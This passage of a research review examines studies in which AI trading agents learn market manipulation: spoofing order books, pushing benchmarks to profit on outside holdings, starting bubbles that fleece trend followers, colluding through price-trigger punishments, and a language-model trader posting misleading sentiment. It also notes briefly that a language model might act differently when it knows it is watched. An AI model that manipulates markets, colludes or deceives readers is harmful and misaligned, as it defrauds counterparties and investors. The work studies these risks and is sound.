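| Amazon, 4 and −4 | 14.5 / 14.5 | 22.1 / 18.3 | 1.1 / 14.4 |
| Cisco, both 0 | 37.3 / 40.3 | 40.9 / 41.0 | 32.6 / 39.8 |
| Cisco, both 4 | 9.5 / 7.7 | 9.4 / 8.7 | 0.0 / 14.9 |
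| Cisco, 4 and −4 | 9.6 / 7.9 | 21.1 / 19.7 | 0.0 / 14.5 |

The corrected order changes one of the paper's conclusions. Cartea and colleagues report that when both market makers start with the same stock, the cautious one disrupts the bold one, which then spoofs much less. The bold one's count for Cisco falls from 40.3 to 8.7 in the printed order, but rises slightly, from 7.7 to 8.7, in the corrected order. The clearest effect of offline training is that spoofing in Cisco more than doubles when one market maker wants to sell and the other wants to buy, so each can use the tilt that the other creates.

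The online results don't depend on the disputed column. When the market makers start with shares to sell or buy back, the cautious one almost stops spoofing and the bold one continues. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which the bold market maker makes the order book lopsided and the cautious one trades on the imbalance. With Cisco and equal inventories, exactly one of them placed a large order in 3 of 50 decisions after offline training and in 31 of 50 after online training. With opposite inventories, the share of large orders that clashed with a large order on the opposite side fell from 4.5% to zero.

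If this interpretation is right, the bold market maker bears the risk of an unwanted fill, and the cautious one benefits without sending any signal. The programs could reach this arrangement without exchanging messages. But the researchers report how often the programs spoofed, not how much each earned, so the cautious program may instead have learned a poor strategy. Q-learning is not generally guaranteed to find the best strategy when another program is learning at the same time. The counts for market makers starting at zero also include sequences that begin with no inventory. García Arenas leaves that case out of the theory because it is unclear whether the program wants to buy or sell.

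### How well the Nasdaq data support the model

Real traders behave differently when the order book is lopsided. Market orders to buy Apple arrived 0.06 times a second in sell-heavy books and 0.53 times a second in buy-heavy ones. The orders in buy-heavy books were smaller on average, but the volume bought was still nearly four times as high. These figures come from observing books that were lopsided for all sorts of reasons, not from placing misleading orders. The model assumes that a book tilted by one large order would have the same effect.

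This assumption probably exaggerates the benefit. An order book can be buy-heavy because the volume of buy orders is high or because the volume of sell orders is low. In the second case, a new sell order joins a short queue and fills sooner. Cartea and colleagues estimated fill probabilities by placing hypothetical orders at the end of the real queue, so their figures include this advantage. A large buy order lengthens the buy queue without shortening the sell queue, at least until other traders react.

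The tilt must also outlast the order that caused it. In the original model, the book is certain to be buy-heavy when the market maker tries to sell, even though its large buy order has already gone. Cartea and colleagues argue that other traders react with a delay and add orders on the same side. In buy-heavy Apple books, traders did add more buy orders (about 464 shares a second) than sell orders (419). But they also cancelled about 427 shares a second of buy orders and only 304 of sell orders, so more volume built up on the sell side. Left to itself, a buy-heavy Apple book was still buy-heavy five seconds later only 32% of the time.

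The researchers relaxed this assumption by letting a large order fail with probability κ. For most of the shares, their conditions still guarantee spoofing as long as κ is no higher than a limit of 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the share. For Cisco and Intel, the limit is between 0.04 and 0.2, so a large order must work at least 80% of the time and in some cases 96%. Cisco's order book rarely swings from one extreme to the other by itself, and the conditions hold only if failed orders cause such swings even less often. The guarantee is therefore weakest for Cisco and Intel, the two shares in which a tilt raises the chance of a sale by the largest proportion.

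The model also overstates the value of a fill, because it counts every share bought at the best bid as an immediate gain of half a spread. A sell-heavy book tends to come before a fall in price, and a bid fills more often in such a book partly because other people are selling to exit their positions. The midpoint may then drop by more than the half-spread the market maker earned by buying. Cartea and colleagues leave out the effect of imbalance on prices. García Arenas argues that including it would make manipulation more attractive, because a false imbalance would move the price in the manipulator's favour. That is plausible for the sale, but the purchase happens in a book that was genuinely sell-heavy. Welcome fills could be much rarer once the model includes this loss.

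In the model, at most one share of a large order can fill, whatever its size. Apple's queues average 583 shares at the best bid and 600 at the best offer, so a trader would need to add more than 600 shares to make the book buy-heavy. For Cisco, the trader would need to add about 2,000. A single large seller could fill hundreds of those shares, and α multiplies the square of the inventory. García Arenas tested a version in which two shares could fill and still found manipulation in Amazon and Cisco, but two is far fewer than the number a large seller could fill.

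Other variations made little difference to whether manipulation appeared. García Arenas still found manipulation when prices drifted upwards and when the market maker could choose among three price levels. In the 2023 paper, it also appeared when trading ended after 30 steps, mainly at inventories close to zero. Unlike Wang and Wellman's simulation, all these versions keep the other traders' responses fixed. García Arenas acknowledges that the probabilities might change as traders adapt, and suggests rechecking the conditions with the new probabilities.

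The model also assumes that the program finds the best strategy, which is reasonable for a table this small. With inventories from −5 to 5, it has 33 situations and about 200 entries, and Q-learning will find the best strategy if the market stays the same and the program tries every action in every situation often enough. The program doesn't need to discover cancellation, because every order expires automatically. But the extra reward for spoofing in Apple is about a fiftieth of a cent per decision, while the value of each share held goes up or down by a cent, so a program learning from experience would need many thousands of trials to detect the difference.

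None of the published experiments shows a program making that discovery. For the single market maker, the researchers used policy iteration, which calculates the best strategy from known probabilities, much as Martínez-Miranda and colleagues did for their grid. The Q-learning programs began with solutions that already included spoofing. Byrd's agent had to find its strategy by trial and error, but in a market where spoofing was far more profitable.

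No agent traded in a live market either. The most direct test would be to place large orders, withdraw them and watch how other traders respond, but that would itself be spoofing. Researchers can instead study how prices move after orders that traders place for their own reasons. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) does this for cryptocurrency exchanges. Its network predicts price movements from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. Cartea and colleagues' model reduces these two features to a choice between small and large orders at the best price.

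## Agents that pay for real trades to move a price

The large orders in Cartea and colleagues' model are cheap because at most one share of each can fill. A trader can also move a price by actually buying, as Ben did in the small order book, but this costs real money. Ben accepted a loss of 180 dollars because he recovered the money through a contract tied to the last traded price. Contracts of this kind are common, and most depend on a financial benchmark, a published number that summarises prices or interest rates.

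The best-known benchmark was LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from one another, which supported more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks reported the figures, although many had a stake in the result. Their reports were cheap talk, and courts have convicted several parties of manipulating the rate since 2012. Regulators and academics then pressed for benchmarks based on actual transactions, which nobody can distort without trading at a bad price. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) tested whether that cost is enough to deter manipulation.

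### The price of moving an average

They used the volume-weighted average price, which earlier research had found fairly hard to manipulate. It is the total money paid divided by the total number of shares traded:

VWAP = Σ (price × shares) / Σ shares.

Suppose other people trade 9,000 shares at $10.00, which is what the shares are worth. Ben buys another 1,000 at $10.10. The benchmark is the average price across all 10,000 shares, so his purchase raises it by one cent, to $10.01. Ben has overpaid by $100. If he holds a contract that pays him the benchmark price on 20,000 shares, he gains $200 on the contract and comes out $100 ahead.

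Let n be the number of shares Ben buys, d the amount he overpays on each, N the total number of shares traded and H the number of shares his contract covers. He loses nd on his purchases, the average rises by nd/N, and the contract gains H times that. His net profit is

nd × (H/N − 1).

Manipulation is therefore profitable whenever the contract covers more shares than went into the average. This holds however much Ben overpays, because overpaying by more moves the benchmark further and increases his gain in proportion to his cost.

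The formula assumes that Ben has no other use for the shares and that his purchases don't change the prices at which others trade. If his buying also raises those prices, a smaller contract is enough. Large contracts are also fairly easy to find. Zhang (2019) notes that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it.

### Forty units on the outside

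Shearer and colleagues' simulated market works much like Wang and Wellman's, but it has only ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. All of them are zero-intelligence traders, who here demand a random profit of up to 1,000 ticks. They can choose how readily to accept a standing offer that gives them only part of that profit.

Nobody can hold more than ten units, but the manipulator also has a benchmark holding of either +40 or −40 units outside the market. Its total payoff is

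trading surplus + holding × benchmark.

Raising the average by 100 ticks is worth 4,000 to a manipulator with a holding of +40. The manipulator first works out a price as an ordinary trader would, then shifts it by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its holding. Suppose a unit is worth 100,400 to the manipulator, which would normally bid 100,000. With a shift of 2,500, it will pay up to 102,500. If the cheapest offer is 101,000, it buys at that price and loses 600. It also raises its asking prices, so it loses some sales.

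The manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 ticks. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria with the same method as Wang and Wellman, running at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies. They tested manipulation in both directions in three markets, which ranged from small shocks with noisy information to large shocks with precise information. In every case they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator did best by choosing 2,500, rather than by trading honestly or distorting prices as much as possible.

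A holding of 40 units could cover the manipulator's losses even if more than 40 units were traded. Unlike Ben, it has some use for what it buys, so it loses less on each overpriced purchase. Taking the cheapest offers may also leave more expensive ones for everyone else.

### Who pays for it

Manipulating reduced the manipulator's trading surplus, but the gain on its benchmark holding more than covered the loss. The ten ordinary traders gained as a group because the manipulator paid them too much or charged them too little, so those who trade with it have no reason to avoid it. In Wang and Wellman's market, by contrast, the traders who learned from the order book lost when there was spoofing.

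Whoever took the other side of the benchmark contract loses money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manipulator loses 60 in the market and gains 100 on its contract, while the ordinary traders gain 50. The other party to the contract loses 100. Of that, 40 goes to the manipulator, 50 goes to the ordinary traders, and 10 is lost because some units end up with people who value them less than others do. Shearer and colleagues report that the market's total surplus rises, but their total includes the manipulator's gain on the contract and omits the other party's loss. Excluding the contract, the surplus from trading falls.

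The other party to a contract tied to a benchmark is also the observer, but an unusual one. They decided to trust the average when they signed, before the misleading trades took place, so they must settle at the published figure even if they suspect that a manipulator distorted it. Ana's victims, by contrast, could have ignored the order book.

In the 2019 experiment, the researchers wrote the price shift into the manipulator's strategy and the agent chose only its size, so the experiment does not show an agent discovering any of this. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward. The pattern of gains and losses was the same. The manipulator earned less in the market but more from its benchmark holding. The traders' combined surplus from trading alone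 fell, but their combined surplus including that holding rose.

Wellman (2023), in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, described this line of research as showing that an AI whose only objective was profit could learn on its own to manipulate a benchmark. That description is fair as long as "profit" includes the outside holding. The researchers gave the program a reason to manipulate the benchmark by counting that holding in its reward, and the program learned how to do it. This could easily happen in a real firm, where one program might trade shares while its reward reflects the value of everything the firm owns. A program rewarded only for its own trades would have no reason to lose money on them to increase the payoff from a contract it knew nothing about.

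### Fifteen million rehearsals

An agent can also recover its losses in the market where it made them. Mizuta gave a program no outside contract and no trading strategy. Every ten time steps, it could buy one share at the best offer, sell one at the best bid, or do nothing, so it could not place a false order. A complete plan was a list of 800 of these choices.

A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable list of actions. It began with 10,000 random lists and ran each through the simulated market. It kept the 400 most profitable unchanged, replaced many of the others with combinations of two successful lists, and altered some of their actions at random. It repeated this process for 1,500 generations, running the market 15 million times in total.

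The other 900 traders expected a return that combined three things:

r = [w₁ log(value / price) + w₂ log(price / earlier price) + w₃ × noise] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

The first term makes traders expect a rise when the share is cheap, and the second makes them expect a recent trend to continue. Each trader's weights were random, with w₁ and w₃ between 0 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 100.

Under the best plan, the program bought heavily around step 2,000, which pushed the price up. Around step 3,000 it was buying much less, but the price kept rising because other traders were following the trend it had started. Between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, it sold to them for more than it had paid. The early purchases were expensive because they pushed the price above what the share was worth. The program recovered that cost from the trend followers, who took the rise as evidence that the price would rise further.

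How far this carries over to other markets depends on the weights given to trends and value, and on how realistic the simulation is. The weight on trends averaged 50, compared with 0.5 for value. The terms they multiply differ in size, so trends didn't necessarily matter a hundred times as much, but the large weight probably made a rise easy to start. Mizuta checked that the simulated prices had occasional extreme moves and spells of high volatility, as real prices do, but many different kinds of trader could produce those patterns.

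The random numbers were also the same in all 15 million runs, so the other traders behaved differently only when the program did. The program could therefore learn that buying at a certain step worked well on this particular day, but its list of actions could not respond to a different day. Mizuta accepts that nobody can test the plan on new data and argues that one success is enough to show that discovery is possible. One success does show that, but one complete search is little evidence of how often or how easily a trading program would make the same discovery.

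### Training on prices that cannot move

In Mizuta's comparison run, the program's trades could not change prices, as in backtesting on historical data. The program bought when the price was below the share's value and did not manipulate. Mizuta concludes that developers who train only by backtesting need not worry that a program will discover manipulation by itself.

The reasoning holds if the program's trades do not affect later prices. A trader's profit before costs is the number of shares held at each step times the next change in price, summed over all steps. The program can therefore profit only by holding shares at the right times, and its reward does not reflect how its purchases would have moved the price.

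A model built on historical data can still let an agent's orders affect the market. Cartea and colleagues' model took its fill probabilities from Nasdaq data but let a large order shift the balance of buy and sell orders in the book, which is why its best strategy could include spoofing. If a program keeps learning after a firm deploys it, its new data will also reflect its own effect on prices, whatever data it learned from before.

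Developers have an ordinary reason to include price impact in training. Someone who must sell a million shares needs a program that accounts for how its early sales will lower the price of the later ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Optimal Execution Strategies* (Micheli and Monod, 2024) trains an agent for this task with price impact that fades over time. An agent trained on prices that its sales didn't affect would have no reason to sell slowly. Removing price impact from training therefore prevents an agent from learning that its trades move prices, which it needs to learn both to discover how to manipulate the market and to sell a large position carefully.

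Newer simulators combine historical data with prices that respond to trades. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) feeds recorded orders into a market that also contains simulated traders, including some who follow trends or the order-book imbalance. Cho's doctoral thesis uses a simulated cryptocurrency exchange to compare market makers trained by reinforcement learning. The exchange reacts to an agent's trades while still tracking an outside price series. Neither simulator is meant to teach manipulation, but they show that a developer can no longer rely on Mizuta's safeguard just because the training data came from a real market.

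### Many small purchases and one sale

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent with price impact but without either an outside contract or trend followers. It had 21 steps in which to trade and had to finish with no shares. In their model, trading v shares moves the price permanently by

θ × |v|^0.1,

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. The trader also pays a temporary cost, which adds κv to the price of a purchase and takes the same amount off the price of a sale. Here θ is 0.0001 and κ is 0.0003.

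With an exponent of 0.1, a trade one tenth the size moves the price 79% as much. Many small purchases therefore raise it far more than one large purchase would. Suppose the trader buys 0.07 shares in each of the first 20 steps and sells all 1.4 at the end. Measured in ten-thousandths:

1. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.77, or 15.3 in total.
2. The average purchase costs 7.5 above the starting price, because the early ones are cheap.
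3. The final sale brings in 11.1 above the starting price, after a temporary cost of 4.2.
4. The profit is 3.6 per share, or about 5.1 on 1.4 shares.

If permanent impact were proportional to trade size, the same plan would lose money at these costs. If trades had no permanent impact, the expected profit of any plan would be −κ Σv², so the best plan would be not to trade. In this model, as in Mizuta's, an agent trained without price impact has no profitable manipulation to learn.

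After 500 training runs, the agent bought during the first 20 steps and sold at the end. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a statistical method that was given the correct form of the model but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives the average profit per round trip in ten-thousandths. The last column shows the profit of a trader who knows everything about the model but can use only one buying speed and one selling speed.

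| Volatility | Learning agent | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Full knowledge, two speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |

At the two lower volatilities, the agent's profit was statistically significant and almost exactly what the steady plan above would earn. At 0.0168, the volatility the researchers based on real Microsoft prices, the agent's profit could have been due to chance, and so could the fully informed trader's. The agent's success therefore comes from markets at least five times calmer than the one the researchers call realistic. Random price moves do not remove the expected profit, but they make it harder to detect. Given how much the agent's results varied at 0.0168, it would take about 30,000 round trips to distinguish a true average profit of 5 from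 chance.

A more serious doubt concerns the reward. The published formula gives the agent

price × v − κv²

at each step, where v is positive for a purchase. Purchases cost money, but this formula credits the agent with their price. The agent therefore has an immediate reason to buy, before it has learned anything about its effect on later prices, and the rule that it must end with no shares forces the sale. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, which matches the real flow of cash, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. That is also a profitable manipulation in this model, where sales lower prices just as purchases raise them, but they do not report what the agent earned from it.

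In both versions, the reward at each step favours one direction and the rules force the reversal. The agent still had to learn how much to trade, and it settled on amounts small enough to be profitable, although it could trade up to 15 shares at a time. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can arrive at a profitable manipulation, but weaker evidence that the agent did so because it had discovered that its own purchases raised the price.

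### A cost that somebody else repays

An observer who sees Ben pay 10.10 for shares worth 10.00 knows what the signal cost him but not what he gains from it. Someone with good news and someone with a large contract can both make this purchase, so the separating condition fails whenever a hidden stake repays the cost.

Two remedies for benchmarks follow from H/N. An administrator can calculate the average from more trades, which raises N, or a regulator can limit the contracts one trader may hold, which lowers H. Shearer and colleagues doubt that administrators will choose the best design on their own. A widely used benchmark is hard to replace even if it is poor, and many benchmarks are by-products of other business and earn their administrators little. International principles and EU rules issued after the LIBOR scandal require sound methods, but as of 2019 regulators had not specified in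 detail how trades should enter a benchmark.

Neither remedy would have stopped Mizuta's program, because it had no contract to limit. It profited from traders who bought because the price had risen, so its gain depended on how they learned from prices. Several learning programs can profit from such traders at once. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that simulated algorithms find ways to collude as well as to manipulate prices.

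## AI speculators that profit from trend followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) models a market in which a few speculators start the trend. Unlike Mizuta's program, they have information about the asset's value, and their trades are large enough to move its price. Trend followers, whom economists call positive-feedback investors, buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against prices that are too high or too low, but constraints such as limited capital stop them from correcting the price completely.

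The researchers trained the speculators by reinforcement learning, with a planning module that predicts how a trade will affect later conditions. Where trend following was strong, the speculators learned to trade aggressively together, push the price away from the asset's value, and then close their positions together at a profit. In Goldstein's example, the value rises, the price rises further, and then the price falls back to the value as the speculators sell. After bad news, they do the reverse and push the price below the value, producing a negative bubble.

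The trend followers are the observers. They correctly take a price rise as a sign that an informed trader is buying, but they misjudge how good the news is.

### One bubble in numbers

The following market is invented. A share trades at $100 when two speculators, Eva and Farid, learn that it is worth $104. The arbitrageurs learn this one round later. They supply every share that the others buy, and want an extra dollar for each additional 1,000 shares, so

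price = arbitrageurs' estimate of value + (speculators' holdings + followers' holdings) / 1,000.

The followers hold 750 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous round. After round 3, trading ends and each share pays out $104.

| Round | Arbitrageurs' estimate | Eva and Farid hold | Followers hold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100.00 |
| 1 | $100 | 8,000 | 0 | $108.00 |
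| 2 | $104 | 8,000 | 6,000 | $118.00 |
| 3 | $104 | 0 | 7,500 | $111.50 |

In round 1, Eva and Farid buy 4,000 shares each, which takes the price $4 above what they know the share is worth. In round 2 they hold while the followers buy. In round 3 they sell everything at $111.50, for a profit of $14,000 each.

The followers lose $95,250. Of that, $67,250 goes to the arbitrageurs, who sell to them at $118 and buy shares back from Eva and Farid a round later. The arbitrageurs don't end the bubble, because they sell more shares only if the price rises further. If they sold twice as many shares for each extra dollar, the same purchases would push the price to a peak of only $109.50, and Eva and Farid would earn $8,250 each.

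The purchases in round 1 are a costly signal in the ordinary sense. Eva and Farid each pay $16,000 more than their shares are worth, and would lose that money if nobody followed them. Unlike Ben, who had an outside contract, they recover the money from the people who believe the signal, as Mizuta's program did.

A follower who knew the speculators' habits could discount the first rise by half, since $8 of buying reflects $4 of news. The second rise, $10 between rounds 1 and 2, is harder to interpret because $4 comes from the arbitrageurs learning the news and $6 from the followers' own purchases. A follower who treats the whole rise as new evidence is partly reacting to other followers.

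### Why each speculator wants to sell first

A single trader would carry out the plan, but Eva and Farid are two traders and face what Dou and colleagues call time inconsistency, which means that once the bubble is large, following the plan is no longer in each speculator's own interest. The table gives Eva's profit for each combination of choices in round 2, assuming that anyone who holds in that round sells in round 3.

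| | Farid holds | Farid sells |
|---|---|---|
| Eva holds | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| Eva sells | $24,000 | $8,000 |

Eva earns more by selling immediately, whatever Farid does. If she sells alone, Farid's decision to hold still supports the price, and she gets $114 a share. Farid faces the same choice, so both sell and earn $8,000 instead of $14,000.

The temptation to sell early depends on the size of the bubble. If they had bought only 1,000 shares each, each would earn $6,125 if both held, but $4,500 by selling alone in round 2. They could then trust each other to wait, because waiting would earn both of them more.

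The other obstacle is weak punishment. Farid can respond to Eva's early sale by selling early in future bubbles, which would leave her with $8,000 each time rather than $14,000. But he can do this only if more bubbles occur. Suppose each new trading opportunity is worth 90% as much to Eva today as the one before it. If every opportunity brings a bubble, losing $6,000 each time costs her $54,000 in today's terms, which is more than the extra $10,000 she gets from selling early. If only one in ten does, the expected cost is $5,400, which is less than $10,000, so she sells early.

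### Rules that respond to prices

In an earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the same three economists studied a simpler kind of coordination. Informed speculators compete away their own profits when they all trade heavily on what they know. The learning programs often traded less aggressively, as a cartel would, without communicating. Their trades understated their information, unlike those of the planning programs, which overstate it.

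When there was little random trading in the market, the earlier programs relied on price triggers. If one of them traded too aggressively, the price crossed a threshold and the others responded by trading aggressively too, without having to identify which program had done it. Profits were also high when there was a lot of random trading, but this was because, after a few bad results, the programs had abandoned aggressive strategies that would have paid. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, the programs didn't collude.

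The planning programs, according to Dou and colleagues, use "compounded price-trigger rules". Goldstein describes the mechanism as similar to the earlier one but more complicated. In the invented market, a rule that combines several triggers could work like this:

1. If the price in round 1 is $108, both speculators have bought, so hold in round 2. If it is only $104, one of them has stayed out, so sell in round 2.
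2. If the price in round 2 is $118, both have held, so cooperate in the next bubble. If it is $114, somebody has sold, so sell early next time.
3. After a betrayal, also trade aggressively on ordinary news until a set number of rounds has passed.

The first trigger checks that the other speculator has joined in before anyone has to rely on them. The second counters the temptation at the peak by making an early sale costly later. The third strengthens a weak punishment by making Eva lose money even when there is no bubble. Suppose she loses $1,000 in each quiet period and, for simplicity, the punishment never ends. With bubbles in one period out of ten, the quiet periods add $8,100 to the $5,400 she already stood to lose. The total is $13,500, so selling early is no longer profitable.

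This works only if the speculators can infer each other's trades from the price. If random trades regularly move the price by $5, a price of $114 might mean that Eva has sold or that an unrelated investor needed cash. A strict trigger would sometimes punish Eva when she hadn't sold early, and a lenient one would let her sell early without consequences.

High profits alone don't show that the programs are enforcing a plan, as the "stupid" collusion in the earlier paper illustrates. Researchers could test for enforcement directly by forcing one trained speculator to sell early, once, and observing how the others respond in that bubble and the next. If the others don't change their behavior, something other than punishment is sustaining their coordination.

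### What the planning module adds

Dou and colleagues write the problem that each speculator faces as

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ E[V(s′) | s, x] }.

Here s is the current state of the market, x is the speculator's trade and u is the immediate profit from that trade. The next state is s′, ρ is the weight on the future, and V is the value of trading optimally from a given state onwards. Buying at $108 loses money in the first term, since the share is worth $104. It is worthwhile only because of the second term, which includes the followers' response.

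Goldstein compares two versions of Q-learning. The basic version, "reactive" Q-learning, adjusts its estimates in response to past outcomes. The planning version, which he also calls "coupled" Q-learning, has additional structure that lets it anticipate how the market will develop. In the simulated market, only the planning version pumped up the price and then unwound its position.

The invented market suggests why. Suppose each speculator has ten possible trades in each round and starts by choosing at random. The chance that both buy the right amount, then both hold, then both sell is one in a million. A reactive learner can make progress without hitting that exact sequence, but it needs experiences in which overpaying turned out well, and these are rare while the other speculator is still acting at random.

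A program that learns how the market responds can learn to profit from trend followers by observing small price rises, including ones it didn't cause. From these it can learn that followers buy 750 shares for each dollar the price rises, and then predict the effect of an $8 rise without having caused one.

An agent can learn to manipulate a market without planning. Byrd's agent learned to spoof with ordinary Q-learning, but it acted alone. Coordinating with another learner is harder, because the value of holding in round 2 depends on whether the other learner also holds.

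The planning version is also closer to what people normally mean by intending an effect. Unlike the Q-table in the small order book, a planner chooses a trade partly because of the market conditions it predicts the trade will create.

### When the reward already asks for manipulation

Dou and colleagues' speculators learn from trading profits, and nothing in their reward favours a bubble as such. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, also train an agent that they call a manipulator, but they define it by its reward. They use hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, and at each step an agent can raise its investment by half, lower it by half or leave it alone. All agents receive a reward for returns, adjusted for risk and trading costs. The manipulator receives an additional

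κ × |e_t − e_{t−1}|,

where e is the fraction invested, from 0 to 1, and κ sets the size of the bonus. Going from nothing to fully invested and back therefore earns a bonus of 2κ, whether or not anybody else notices. The researchers intend this as a stylised stand-in for wash trading (trading with oneself to create false activity) and front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order).

The agent learns to trade in and out frequently because it receives a bonus for doing so. Short-term volatility had the greatest influence on its decisions, possibly because the reward formula divides trading costs, but not the bonus, by recent volatility. The costs of frequent trading therefore reduce the reward least when prices are volatile.

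This manipulator also has nobody to mislead, because Aldridge and colleagues trained each type of agent separately on recorded prices that its trades could not change, as in Mizuta's comparison run. The manipulator had the fewest spells of heavy losses but the longest ones. These losses were in the agent's own portfolio, so they don't measure harm to a market, and the pilot had only one training run per configuration. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions about behaviour are in the reward function and that their agents do not interact. Their experiment tests how a trader with a given objective behaves, so it can't show whether a trader with an ordinary objective would discover manipulation.

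The trend follower in the same paper receives a bonus for being invested when recent prices have risen, so momentum dominates its decisions. Dou and colleagues also assume that trend followers exist, but not that speculators exploit them. In *Do AI-Algorithmic Traders Lead to Market Instability?*, Pelger (2025) reports that better-informed algorithmic traders behaved manipulatively in another simulated market, so the finding doesn't rest on one group's model alone.

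### From the laboratory to the market

Goldstein argues that simulations of this kind are more credible than experiments on people, who may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory rather than a real market. Trading algorithms, he says, "do not know the difference between the two", so doubts about whether the results apply to real markets are unlikely.

He is right that a Q-learning program will not behave better because a researcher is watching, and that it can't guess what the experiment is about. A language model might, because it can read a description of its situation. But the results could also fail to carry over because the laboratory market may reward different behaviour from the real one. An algorithm that can't tell two markets apart still learns different things from them, as Mizuta's program did with and without price impact.

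Who the agents train with also matters. Speculators that learn together in one simulation can adapt to each other's behaviour over a long period, whereas real firms train their programs separately, with different methods and data, and replace them whenever they choose. Cartea and colleagues' two market makers behaved very differently depending on whether they had continued to learn together. A useful test would be to pair speculators from separate training runs. If Eva's program treats $118 as the sign of cooperation and Farid's treats $112 as the sign, each may respond to the other's normal behaviour as if it were a break in cooperation.

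Real data can't yet settle the question because, as Goldstein points out, researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. This is part of his argument for relying on simulations. It is a good reason to run them and to take their warnings seriously, but it doesn't make the simulated followers more realistic.

Other traders might also see the bubble coming. Goldstein, Dou and two other economists have begun to study this in *The Limits of AI Trading* (2026), which compares learning programs with human traders who reason strategically and anticipate the programs' behaviour. The first theoretical results, presented in Goldstein's slides, suggest that humans may keep an advantage in many cases. An outsider who recognised the pattern could avoid losses and also set Eva and Farid against each other. If the outsider sold 4,000 shares in round 2 of the invented market, the price would be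 $114 instead of $118. Eva and Farid could not distinguish this from a betrayal, so it would activate their triggers.

### Followers who have seen a bubble before

The trend followers in the invented market lose $95,250 and would trade the same way next time, though real ones might not. Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained traders by reinforcement learning in a simulated market. Traders with no experience of price bubbles behaved like short-term trend followers, while those with such experience behaved like value traders, who compare the price with what they think the share is worth.

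The speculators' profit is sensitive to how many followers keep trading. If a third of the followers gave up, so that the rest held 500 shares per dollar of price rise rather than 750, the price would peak at $116 and then fall to $108 when Eva and Farid sold. They paid $108, so they would earn nothing. They could still make $6,000 apiece from a smaller bubble by buying 2,000 shares each at $104 and selling at $107. So if only some of the followers learn to stop, the bubble can shrink without disappearing.

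Learning might still leave many trend followers in the market. When bubbles are rare, following trends can be profitable for long periods between them, particularly if informed traders usually buy because they have good news. When some followers quit, trend following becomes safer for those who remain, as with learning from the order book in Wang and Wellman's market. New traders also arrive without the experience that led others to quit. The number of followers could settle at a level where creating bubbles is still profitable, or just below it. Testing this would require a simulation in which speculators and followers both learn and followers can leave.

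Some of the newcomers may be programs. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that language models trading in a simulated market also formed their expectations by extrapolating from recent prices.

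## Language-model traders that post online and follow others

In a pump-and-dump scheme, someone who owns a share praises it in public to raise its price, then sells to the buyers this attracts. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tested whether a program would learn a similar strategy if its only goal was profit and it could post on social media.

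### A trader that chooses its tone

Byrd replayed five days of complete Nasdaq order records for eight companies' shares and one index fund through a simulated exchange. Two programs traded alongside the recorded orders, one that learns and one that reads social media. About every thirty seconds, the learning trader received data on its holdings and open orders, along with recent snapshots of the order book, and produced two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares held or owed. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of its next post.

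The trader chose the tone of each post as a number. Byrd's software turned that number into words such as "extremely negative" and gave them, along with the latest orders, to Llama 3.2, a small language model. Llama then wrote the post as an opinionated analyst who felt that way. After the trader chose a very high number, one post predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple.

The reward was the percentage change in the value of the trader's portfolio since its last action. The trader learned with TD3, a relative of Q-learning for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network chooses the action, and two others estimate Q, its long-run reward. Both estimates move towards

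reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂),

where γ is the weight on future rewards, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two networks' estimates for the next step. Using the lower one makes the trader less likely to pursue an action that one network overrates by mistake. A change of tone can therefore gain credit only through what later happens to the portfolio.

The trading networks never receive the text of a post, nor Llama the trader's holdings, so neither contains the whole scheme, even if together they mislead people.

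The reader traded about once a minute, using a random sample of recent posts. A separate language model labelled each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The reader added up the confidences for each label and traded as if the price would move in the direction of the label with the highest total. For example, if the positive posts in its sample added up to 2.0 and the negative ones to 1.8, it would buy. One more negative post with a confidence of 0.9 would make it sell instead.

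### Why the reader believes the posts

The posts are cheap talk, and the trader's reward includes no penalty for false ones. A reader who knew the trader was about to sell an asset would have no reason to believe its praise of that asset.

Byrd's reader can't reason this way, because it follows a fixed rule that ignores who wrote a post. Most of the feed also came from authors with no motive to mislead. Byrd created these posts by giving Llama short sequences of real orders and asking it to write as an analyst or a trader. For the traders' posts, Byrd matched the tone to the direction of the next recorded order, so they contained real information about what came next. The learning trader's posts were mixed in with them, like false orders among sincere ones in an order book.

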